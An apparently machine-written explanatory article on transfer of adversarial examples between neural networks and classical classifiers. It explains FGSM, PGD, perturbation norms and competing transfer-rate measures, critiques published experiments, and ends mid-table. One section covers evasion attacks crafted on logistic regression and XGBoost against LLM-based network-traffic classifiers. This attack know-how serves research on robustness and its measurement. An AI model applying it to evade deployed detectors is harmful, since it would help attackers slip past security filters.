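# Transfer of adversarial examples between neural networks and classical classifiers

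## How transfer between different kinds of classifier is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail, or 0 to 9 for a picture of a handwritten digit. The term comes from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on neural networks that recognise images, but two groups had already demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

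Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input crafted to mislead one model also misleads another that the attacker never examined, sometimes one that works on quite different principles. An attacker can therefore develop examples on their own model and use them against someone else's. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) takes transfer as a sign that different algorithms learn similar decision boundaries, the dividing lines between classes. The strength of that inference depends on how often different kinds of model make the same errors. Published transfer rates vary widely. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compares five kinds of classifier and reports rates from under 1% to over 91%. Some of the variation between studies comes from differences in how they count transfer.

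In a transfer experiment, the experimenter crafts adversarial examples on a source model (also called a surrogate) and tests them on a target model. A substitute is a source model that the attacker trains on labels obtained by querying the target. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A transfer attack is white-box towards the source and black-box towards the target. In many laboratory experiments, access to the target falls between the two, because the experimenter trains both models on the same dataset with the same input features, which a real attacker might not have.

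"Small" needs a number. Write δ for the list of changes made to an input, one per coordinate (per pixel, for an image). Three norms are in common use:

- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 is the summed change, Σ |δᵢ|.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the experimenter allows. The choice of norm matters because it can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting all 784 pixels of an image by 0.25 gives an L∞ size of 0.25, an L2 size of 7 and an L1 size of 196. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in all three norms, so it is the larger change under L∞ but much the smaller under L2 and L1.

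### How the classifiers decide

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With more than two classes, it keeps one set of weights per class and picks the class with the highest score. Its input gradient is easy to compute. This vector gives the rate at which the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) changes as each feature changes. With two classes, the gradient lies along the same line at every input.

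A linear support vector machine (SVM) also takes a weighted sum, but its training chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Papernot and colleagues list SVMs as non-differentiable, which is true of the final label because it jumps from one class to the other. But the score that determines the label is smooth and has a constant gradient, and their attack on the SVM moves inputs along that gradient.

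An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores an input using a weighted sum of its similarities to selected training points, instead of a weighted sum of its features. Each similarity falls off with distance as exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), so the boundary can curve around clusters of data. The score has a gradient everywhere, but when γ is large the gradient becomes tiny far from the training points.

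A decision tree applies threshold tests, each on a single feature (such as whether pixel 300 is brighter than 0.4), until the input reaches a leaf with a class label. The output is constant inside the box of inputs that lead to one leaf, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random resample of the data and with random restrictions on the features it may test, and combines their votes. Its output is also piecewise constant, but it changes in more places and by smaller amounts.

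The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) trains only by storing the data. To label an input, it finds the k closest stored points and takes the most common label among them. It has no useful gradient, so to attack it with gradient methods, Papernot and colleagues substituted a smoothed version in which every stored point contributes to the prediction with a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input.

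A neural network passes the input through successive layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, also computes the input gradient.

Neural networks, logistic regression, and linear and kernel SVMs can serve directly as sources for gradient attacks, whereas decision trees, forests and nearest neighbours need a search procedure or a smooth approximation of the model. Any of these classifiers can be the target, because the experimenter only has to feed it the finished examples and read the labels.

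### Crafting the examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in every coordinate, in whichever direction raises the source's loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its true label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For two-class logistic regression the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the same L∞ limit increases the loss more. For a network it relies on approximating the loss as linear near x.

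"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains why such small steps suffice. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, an FGSM step shifts its score by εmn, which grows with the number of coordinates even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Random noise has an average effect of zero on the score because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 784 weights of a linear MNIST model have the same size. The FGSM step then shifts the score by 784εm, which is about 28 times the typical shift of √784εm = 28εm from randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel.

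Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L∞ budget this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD usually raises the source's loss further than FGSM does. It can also finish with some coordinates short of the limit, whereas FGSM moves practically every coordinate the full ε, so two attacks with the same L∞ budget may differ in L2 size.

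### Three rates from one experiment

Suppose an experimenter crafts adversarial versions of 1,000 inputs. The source classifier gets 400 of them wrong. The target classifier gets 640 wrong, including 350 of the 400 that the source gets wrong. The target also gets 100 of the unaltered inputs wrong, which is its clean error.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer rate | 640 ÷ 1,000 | 64% |
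| Conditional transfer rate | 350 ÷ 400 | 87.5% |
| Rise over clean error | 64% − 10% | 54 percentage points |

All three are correct, and an author could report any of them as "the transfer rate". The first two differ because of the 600 inputs on which the attack on the source failed. The target still misclassifies 290 of those, or 48%.

The literature has no standard measure of transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, reports the raw rate, which is the share of all adversarial examples that fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the conditional rate, which counts only the examples that fool the source and gives the share of them that also fool the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports both, on the grounds that a real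 adversary alters every available image without first picking out the successful ones. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) likewise distinguishes "error" from "untargeted transfer rate" (an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label rather than requiring a particular one).

Some papers define the rate more strictly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) computes it only over inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack and the source misclassified after it. It argues against the joint rate, 350 out of 1,000 in the invented example, because that figure depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) includes all inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. If the target still misclassifies all 100 inputs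 it got wrong before the attack, the rate in the example is 540 out of 900, or 60%.

The raw rate and the rise over clean error are the relevant figures for a defender who wants to know how much damage an attack would do. The conditional rate is a closer measure of shared weaknesses, but it has its own bias. The inputs that fool the source are likely to be those nearest its boundary, and if the same images are hard for both models, the target may misclassify them under almost any perturbation.

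### Why two published rates may not be comparable

The most common problem in comparing transfer rates is that the attacks use perturbations of different sizes. Papernot and colleagues' attack on decision trees, for example, made changes with an average L1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on their other source models, so a low transfer rate from trees to other models may reflect the smaller perturbations. Equal values of ε can also mislead, because 0.15 on pixels that range from 0 to 1 is a different amount of change from 0.15 on features measured in standard deviations.

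Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that at the usual image budget of 16/255, the distortion may lower accuracy across many models whether or not they share any weakness. They use 4/255 as their main setting and score the models only on images that all of them classify correctly before the attack. As a further check, they run targeted attacks at 16/255, because general distortion seldom makes a model predict the particular label the attacker chose.

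Weak white-box success also distorts comparisons. If an attack barely works on its own source, a low raw rate on the target is little evidence about transfer. Some authors correct for this by division, but they use different denominators. Wang and colleagues divide the target's error by its white-box error, meaning its error on examples crafted with full knowledge of that same target. In the invented example, a white-box error of 80% would give 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8. Dividing by the source's success rate instead gives 64 ÷ 40 = 1.6, which looks like very strong transfer but may mean only that the target is fragile.

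A noise control detects fragility by adding random changes of the same size to the same inputs and recording the target's error. In the invented example, if noise alone produced 500 errors, little of the 64% would be evidence of transfer. If it produced 110, nearly all the rise would come from the direction of the change. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) includes such a test, with Gaussian noise on its 100 images. In the targeted setting, noise never produced the chosen label on any of five models.

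A subtler discrepancy arises when authors count changed predictions instead of wrong ones. Papernot and colleagues formally define the rate as counting inputs on which the target's answer changes, but their text describes the rates as misclassifications. The two counts differ on inputs that the target misclassified before the perturbation. If its answer stays the same, the input counts only as an error, and if the perturbation happens to correct it, the input counts only as a change. The difference is slight for accurate models, but not for a target that starts at 10% or 20% error.

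In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (November 2026), Alevcan, Ali and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest that classifies Windows program files as malicious or benign, then tested the network's adversarial examples on the forest. The peak success rate was 52.9% for FGSM and 45.2% for PGD. They conclude that single-step attacks transfer better because PGD overfits the source. However, the success rates include errors the forest already makes on 11.8% of unaltered files. Subtracting that baseline reduces the 52.9% peak to a rise of 41.1 points, and the 18.9% rate at the smallest budget to a rise of 7.1 points. PGD's changes were also 21.4% smaller in L2 on average, and the paper reports no noise control, so some of FGSM's advantage may come from making larger changes.

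The paper's "transferability score" divides the forest's error by the network's. Working backwards from the published figures gives a network error of about 66% at all eight budgets and for both attacks, although the text says this error rises with the budget. Dividing by a constant only rescales the forest's error, so the score adds no information beyond the raw error rate. The figures also don't show PGD raising the network's error more than FGSM does, which the overfitting explanation requires.

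### A worked example in two dimensions

*Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models, generates 2,250 points in the plane, in three round clusters centred at (−2, 0), (2, −2) and (2, 2). It then rescales both coordinates to the range 0 to 1. The source classifier is a linear SVM. The targets are another linear SVM, an RBF SVM, logistic regression, k-NN with 40 neighbours, a decision tree of depth 3 and a forest of 30 trees. Each target misclassifies at most 1.6% of 250 unaltered test points.

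The attack, which SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning* describes as a form of PGD with a line search, has an L2 budget of 0.4. It pushes every test point as far as it can towards class 2, one of the three classes. This raises the targets' average error to 66.13%, or 992 wrong answers out of 1,500.

An average error rate of 66.13% means that the six targets misclassified nearly every point that the attack could flip. The clusters are of roughly equal size, so about a third of the test points already belong to class 2, and pushing them further into their own class leaves their labels correct. Only points from the other two classes can normally be flipped, which limits the error rate to about two thirds. The tutorial calls the average a "transfer rate", but it is a raw error rate over all three classes. Computed over the two vulnerable classes alone, it would be close to 100%.

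The code mistakenly trains the source and targets on the same 1,000 points, although the text describes separate training sets. The linear SVM among the targets therefore has the same data and settings as the source, so the test on it is effectively white-box. A later version from SecML corrects this by training the source and targets on different points. The average changes only slightly, to 65.87%, so the shared data did not produce the result.

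The size of the budget explains more. Before rescaling, the data span roughly nine units in each direction, so a move of 0.4 equals about 3.6 units, while the cluster centres are only 4 to 4.5 units apart. The attack therefore moves a typical point most of the way to another cluster. Anyone looking at the plot would now assign the point to class 2, so it is reasonable for a target classifier to do the same.

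Even so, the example shows that lacking a gradient is not enough to protect a classifier from transfer, since the tree, the forest and k-NN have none and fail along with the rest. Where such models resist in other experiments, the reason must lie in the number of dimensions, the data or the budget. Here, with two coordinates and three well-separated clusters, the boundaries of an accurate classifier can vary only a little. They can vary far more for images with hundreds of pixels, so two models can agree on almost every real digit but respond differently to changes not found in real digits. One measure of that difference is the angle between the models' input gradients, which *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies as one of three quantities that govern transfer.

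## Linear classifiers and neural networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", also contains an early test of transfer between linear classifiers and neural networks. The test used six models trained on MNIST. Three are linear softmax classifiers, which extend logistic regression to ten classes. They differ only in the strength λ of their weight decay, which keeps the weights small by penalizing their squares. Two are networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at 0 and 1. One has 100 units per hidden layer and the other has 200. The sixth is an autoencoder model, in which a layer of 400 units first learned to reconstruct the images and a softmax classifier then learned to label them from that layer's output.

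For each image, an optimiser searched for the smallest L2 change that made the source model predict a chosen wrong label. Every example therefore fools its own source, so the raw and conditional transfer rates are the same. The table shows the percentage of images that each target misclassified. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by 28 gives the L2 size, so 0.062 corresponds to about 1.7.

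| Source of the change | Linear, λ=10⁻⁴ | Linear, λ=10⁻² | Linear, λ=1 | Network 100-100 | Network 200-200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training error) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Linear, λ=10⁻⁴ | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ=10⁻² | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ=1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
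| Network 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Network 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The fairest comparison of the two directions uses sources with similar distortion. The linear classifier with the least weight decay and the two sigmoid networks all needed distortion of about 0.06. At that size, adversarial examples transferred mainly from the networks to the linear classifier. The linear classifier's examples fooled the networks only 2% and 3.9% of the time, while the networks' examples produced 28.9% and 38.2% error on the linear classifier, 22 and 32 percentage points above its error on unaltered images.

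With more weight decay, the linear classifiers became much better sources of transferable adversarial examples and much harder to fool with transferred ones. Both sigmoid networks misclassified nearly half the examples made on the λ=1 classifier, while the networks' examples raised that classifier's error by less than 3 points. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* also found strongly regularised surrogates to be good sources. But in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, the regularised classifiers' examples also had larger perturbations, up to 2.4 times the size of the networks'.

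In a second experiment in the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half, trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third on the other, and perturbed the test images. Examples made using one of the first two networks fooled the other 6.25% of the time at a distortion of 0.059, and 96% of the time when the perturbations were scaled up to 0.1 in the same direction. For the third network, the rate rose from 5.1% to 22%. A minimum-distortion attack stops as soon as it crosses the source model's decision boundary, so a target model whose boundary lies slightly further in that direction still classifies the image correctly. Examples made using the regularised linear classifiers may therefore have transferred well partly because their perturbations were larger.

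The noise rows show that pixel changes of this size are not enough on their own to make the networks fail. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors on either sigmoid network, whereas the λ=10⁻² classifier's examples, with the same distortion, caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%. Noise of 0.3 caused about 5%. For the linear target with λ=1, however, this noise was as damaging as the networks' examples, so the results in that column are not evidence of transfer from networks. The comparison with noise also doesn't test whether an adversarial change makes a digit look like another digit. This is a real possibility for the λ=1 source, because heavy weight decay pulls linear weights towards differences between class averages.

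Nearly all the transfer rates in the table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests they come from 256 images or a small multiple of that. With 256 images, sampling error could move a rate near 30% by almost 6 points either way. The gap between 2% and 28.9% is far too large to be sampling error, but differences of three or four points could easily be.

### Why a linear score is easy to move

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neither is necessary, because a linear model with enough inputs is already vulnerable. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, FGSM with step size ε shifts its score by εmn, which equals ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. For a two-class classifier with bias b and labels y of +1 or −1, this shift reduces the margin y(w·x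 + b), which is positive when the classification is correct. Any input with a margin smaller than ε‖w‖₁ is therefore misclassified.

Suppose a logistic regression model has 784 weights with an average magnitude of 0.05. Their L1 norm is 39.2, so a step of ε = 0.25 shifts the score, which is the logarithm of the odds, by 9.8. An image with a score of 5 has a 99.3% probability of belonging to the right class, according to the model. The step lowers the score to −4.8 and the probability to 0.8%. With ε = 0.1, the score shifts by only 3.9, so the probability falls to about 75% and the predicted label stays the same.

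Real classifiers behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the same ε gave 99.9% error for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Maxout networks are made of linear pieces, as are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Sigmoid units are not, but designers usually tune them to stay in the range where their response is nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the near-linearity that makes networks easier to train also makes them vulnerable to attacks that need little computation.

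If an attacker instead computes the step on another linear model with weights v, the target's margin falls by ε Σ wᵢ sign(vᵢ), provided that both models associate positive scores with the same class. Let p be the share of the target's total weight magnitude that lies on coordinates where the two models' weights have the same sign. The fall is (2p − 1)ε‖w‖₁. At p = 0.5 the attack has no effect. At p = 0.75 it keeps half its strength. In the example above, that shifts the score by 4.9, just too little to flip a score of 5. At p = 0.8 the shift is 5.9 and the label flips. Two models can therefore have weights of opposite sign on many pixels and still share adversarial examples, if ε is large enough.

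Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. They tested this by comparing the wrong labels that different models assigned to adversarial examples. A linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as a maxout network on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the network, and on 84.6% of those that fooled both. Dividing the two figures implies that about 65% of the examples that fooled the network also fooled the linear classifier. By the same calculation, about 29% also fooled a shallow RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to stored centres. The test had no noise control and did not cover transfer from the linear classifier to the network.

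Linearity accounts for how common adversarial examples are, but it doesn't readily explain the asymmetry in Szegedy and colleagues' table. The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source. The networks and the least regularised linear classifier also needed changes of about the same average size, so their boundaries lay at similar average distances from the images. If both kinds of model were close to linear, the rates in the two directions should have been closer than 2% and 28.9%. Part of the difference may come from images near the linear classifier's boundary, since it already mislabelled 6.7% of the training images and probably only just got others right, whereas the networks labelled every training image correctly. Curvature in the networks' boundaries may also contribute.

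### Directions that fool every accurate classifier

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, asked whether some adversarial directions must transfer between models regardless of how the models were trained. They call v an adversarial direction for a classifier at a correctly labelled point x if the classifier gives x + cv a different label for some positive c, however large.

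Let S be a set of labelled points that some linear boundary separates perfectly, and let w\* be the weights of the SVM with the widest margin on S. The basic theorem is that −yw\* is an adversarial direction for every linear classifier that labels S correctly, at every point of S. The proof uses a standard fact about SVMs, that w\* is a weighted sum of the training points:

w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

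Any other accurate classifier, with weights w and bias b, satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 at each point. Multiplying each inequality by αᵢ and summing cancels the bias and leaves w·w\* > 0. The weights of every accurate linear classifier therefore have a positive component along w\*, so a long enough step against w\* moves any positive point across the boundary. A long enough step along w\* does the same for any negative point.

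Real classifiers make mistakes and learn from different samples, so a further theorem takes two linear classifiers without bias terms, trained on independent samples of n points from the same distribution. It assumes that no input is longer than R and no weight vector longer than B, and that each classifier labels all but a share ρ of its own training points correctly with a score of at least 1. It also assumes that each classifier's errors are independent of the other's. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single SVM direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

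(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points from each sample. For n = 10,000, ρ = 5% and BR = 10, this guarantees about 5,790 points, or 58%. A similar result holds for linear classifiers with many classes.

Among neural networks, the theorem covers only a narrow family, which have one hidden layer of ReLUs, a single output, and no negative weights from the hidden layer to the output. These networks assign the label +1 when the output exceeds a threshold. Their output is a convex function of the input, meaning that its graph curves only upwards. If such a network fits the data, its output is higher at any data point labelled +1 than at any data point labelled −1. A convex function that rises along some direction must eventually rise without limit along that direction from every starting point. The direction from the negative point to the positive point is therefore adversarial for every such network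 that fits the data, at every input that the network correctly labels −1. The guarantee does not extend to inputs labelled +1 or to networks with negative output weights, which practical networks normally have.

If a linear boundary separates the data, this direction also works against every accurate linear classifier at points labelled −1. The SVM direction, however, need not work against the networks. Charles and colleagues give a counterexample with positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The network printed in their appendix mislabels some of these points, but the example works if the output is max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − ½), which is 0.5 at both positive points and 0 at the negative one. The SVM direction is straight up, but this output depends only on x₁, so the negative point keeps its label however far up it moves.

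The main gap in these theorems is the size of the step. For example, with positive points at (0, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1), the SVM direction is vertical. A line through the origin that leans one degree from the vertical also separates the classes. An attacker moving straight down from (1, 1) must go about 58 units to change that classifier's answer, although the classes are only 2 units apart. The paper states that one step size suffices for all accurate classifiers and all points in S, but its proof covers only the point with the smallest margin under each classifier, and this example contradicts the broader statement. For the ReLU networks, the direction is the difference between a negative and a positive example, so a full step can turn one real input into another, which is too large a change to count as a small perturbation.

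The theorems also establish only that a shared direction exists. An attacker who follows the gradient of a particular source model may move in a different direction. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with two accurate linear classifiers for which the most direct attack on each fails to fool the other.

Their MNIST experiment does limit this inference. They trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 networks, each on 10,000 random training images, and attacked 1,000 test images per model using 40 gradient steps, with L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. They also tested random changes of the same L∞ size. The networks' examples lowered the SVMs' accuracy well below its level under random changes, though less than examples from other SVMs did. The SVMs' examples were only slightly more effective than random changes against the networks. The asymmetry is in the same direction as between Szegedy and colleagues'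 least regularised models, but here the budgets were equal. The paper plots the accuracies without listing the values, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to state precisely.

### Language models as targets

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) suggests that a linear source can do far better against a much larger neural network. The targets are language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that label network connections as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The sources are logistic regression, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The targets read each connection's features, such as its duration and the bytes sent, as text, while the sources read them as numbers.

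The attack was a 20-step form of PGD that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, because trees have no useful gradient. It could change only the features that a sender controls directly, 14 to 27 depending on the dataset. The L∞ budgets were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 of each feature's range in the training data. Li counts success as the share of connections that the target labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so the target's clean errors do not inflate the rate. Li reports clean performance as macro-F1, which averages a score for false alarms and missed cases across the classes. A perfect score is 1.

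| Dataset | Target | Clean macro-F1 | Logistic source | XGBoost source | Small-network source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | LLaMA3-8B | 0.68 | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.312 |
| NSL-KDD | Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.422 | 0.303 | 0.257 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.774 |
| RT-IoT2022 | Gemma2-9B | 0.96 | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.520 |
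| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.404 | 0.594 | 0.499 |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.99 | 0.566 | 0.479 | 0.478 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.396 |
| Mean | | | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.496 |

The three averages are almost identical, but each is based on only two random seeds, and the sources differ by up to 0.19 on a single target. An attacker apparently gains little by replacing logistic regression with a more complex source. It is less clear whether the sources and targets share weaknesses, because the language models may simply be fragile.

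Li compared the attack with random changes to the same features only for the XGBoost source, against LLaMA3-8B on two datasets with a budget of 0.15. On RT-IoT2022 the attack succeeded 60.7% of the time and random changes 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021 the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%, so random changes achieved nearly three-quarters of the attack's success rate overall. When Li wrote the same features in JSON, a structured text format, random changes did slightly better than the attack on RT-IoT2022 and 12 percentage points better on HIKARI-2021. The attack's 12.6% on HIKARI-2021 is far below the 47.9% for the same source and target in the main comparison, and Li does not explain the difference.

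The small effect of the budget also suggests fragility. With XGBoost as the source, average success against the language models on NSL-KDD rose only from 27.4% to 28.9% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.50. An attack that depended on pushing inputs across a boundary should gain much more from a fiftyfold increase. One possible cause is that the attack leaves long decimals in the text where a real connection would have whole numbers. Rounding them on NSL-KDD cut success by 22–26% at budgets of 0.15 and above but made no difference at 0.01, so the decimals are at most part of the cause.

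An ordinary neural network that took the features as numbers was much harder to fool. Examples crafted on XGBoost fooled it 0.9–6.4% of the time on four datasets and 22.2% on CIC-IDS-2018. Li did not test the logistic model's examples on this network, or compare those examples with random changes, so the 0.505 average is weak evidence about transfer from linear models to neural networks in general.

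### Other recent tests with classical sources

Trees have been more effective sources against networks designed for tables of numbers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used a genetic search to craft examples on a random forest and on XGBoost, then measured how much they lowered the recall of seven such networks, meaning the share of truly positive cases still labeled positive. On average, the forest's examples lowered recall by 18.8 points on credit applications, 16.5 on phishing addresses and 3.5 on intensive-care records. XGBoost's lowered it by 23.8, 18.5 and 9.8 points. The effect varied widely between networks. On the credit data, XGBoost's examples cut one network's recall from 68.1% to 30.3% and another's only from 66.0% to 63.8%. The paper compares these results with recall on unaltered data but not on randomly changed data, and it includes no linear source.

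*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) reports a much higher transfer rate. In it, a program learned by trial and error to disguise network scans from an XGBoost detector, and its strategies evaded a convolutional network 96.8–99.8% of the time. However, these strategies are sequences of actions rather than small perturbations, and the paper cautions that one of the two 99.8% results reflects a largely fixed sequence that was not specific to XGBoost.

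In traffic studies, altered feature values may also describe connections that could not exist. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) crafted examples on a small neural network and tested them on an SVM and other classifiers. Filtering out the invalid examples reduced the paper's measure of attack severity by 52.1% for PGD against the SVM. Li's attack changes only the features the sender controls but does not preserve the relationships between features, so some of its successful examples may also be invalid.

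*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compared logistic regression on word frequencies with DistilBERT, a small language model, on 275 altered e-mails that other researchers had crafted without using either model. Both models misclassified the same 75 e-mails, while logistic regression alone misclassified another 24 and DistilBERT alone another 25. If their errors were independent, they would share about 36. But both models might also have misclassified the unaltered versions of the same e-mails, which the study did not test. Logistic regression labelled 78 of the 112 legitimate messages as phishing and DistilBERT labelled 85. These made up most of each model's errors, and could also occur if the legitimate mail in this collection differs from the mail in the training data.

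## The 2016 transfer matrix for five kinds of classifier

Most early tests of transfer used a neural network as the source, the target or both. Papernot and colleagues tested every pairing of five common techniques on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and nearest neighbours. They distinguished intra-technique transfer, between models of the same kind, from cross-technique transfer, between models of different kinds, and expected both to be "consistently strong". The transfer rates ranged from under 1% to over 91%, partly because of real differences between the classifiers and partly because of how the experiment compared them.

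### The models and the two experiments

The network has four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, then two layers of 100 ReLUs and a softmax output. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any one unit. The logistic regression classifier uses a softmax over the ten classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses k = 1, so it assigns the label of the closest training image. The SVM classifier combines ten two-class SVMs, each trained to separate one digit from the rest, and picks the digit whose SVM gives the highest score.

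For the intra-technique experiment, Papernot and colleagues split the 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set, for 25 models in all. They used each model to craft adversarial versions of the 10,000 test images, then tested these on the other four models of the same kind.

For the cross-technique experiment, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images, whereas the models in the first experiment had learned from separate images. They then tested the adversarial examples made against each model on the other kinds. They also added a sixth target, an ensemble that outputs the most common label among the five models' predictions. They used the ensemble only as a target because they had no attack designed for it.

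### Crafting examples on each model

Papernot and colleagues attacked the network and logistic regression with FGSM. They also used it on a smoothed version of nearest neighbours, which gives class c the probability

p(c | x) = Σ_{z in class c} exp(−‖z − x‖²) / Σ_{all z} exp(−‖z − x‖²)

where z runs over the training images. Suppose only two of these matter: a, of the correct class, at a squared distance of 30 from the input, and b, of another class, at 33. The correct class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. The gradient of the loss points along b − a, so FGSM brightens every pixel that is brighter in b than in a and darkens every pixel that is darker. Before any clipping, this shifts the difference between the two squared distances by 2ε‖b − a‖₁. If a and b differ by 60 in L1, a step of 0.25 shifts it by 30, ten times the amount needed to bring the input closer to b. The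 real classifier has thousands of other stored images, however, and one with the correct label may now be the closest.

For the SVM, Papernot and colleagues devised a step that needs no optimisation. If the SVM assigns the image to class k, whose two-class SVM has weights w_k, the adversarial example is

x′ = x − ε · w_k / ‖w_k‖

Here ε is the L2 length of the step, not a limit on the change to each pixel as in FGSM. The step lowers the score for class k by ε‖w_k‖. If that score is 1.2 and ‖w_k‖ is 0.6, a step of 1.5 reduces the score to 0.3 and a step of 5 to −1.8. The predicted label changes once some other digit has a higher score.

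The attack on the tree starts from the leaf that the image reaches. It climbs to the parent node and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different label, climbing further if it finds none. It then alters the pixels tested along the path to the new leaf so that the image reaches it. For example, suppose a tree labels an image 7 because pixel 412 is brighter than 0.1, and would otherwise have labelled it 9. Darkening that pixel to just below 0.1 changes the label to 9. Papernot and colleagues found that the attack altered very few pixels, although it does not search for the smallest possible change. ART, a Python library of attacks on machine-learning models, includes this attack and gives an example in which it changes two of a tree's four features.

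The settings differed between the two experiments:

| Source | Attack | ε, intra-technique | ε, cross-technique | Average L1 change, cross-technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | FGSM on smoothed model | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
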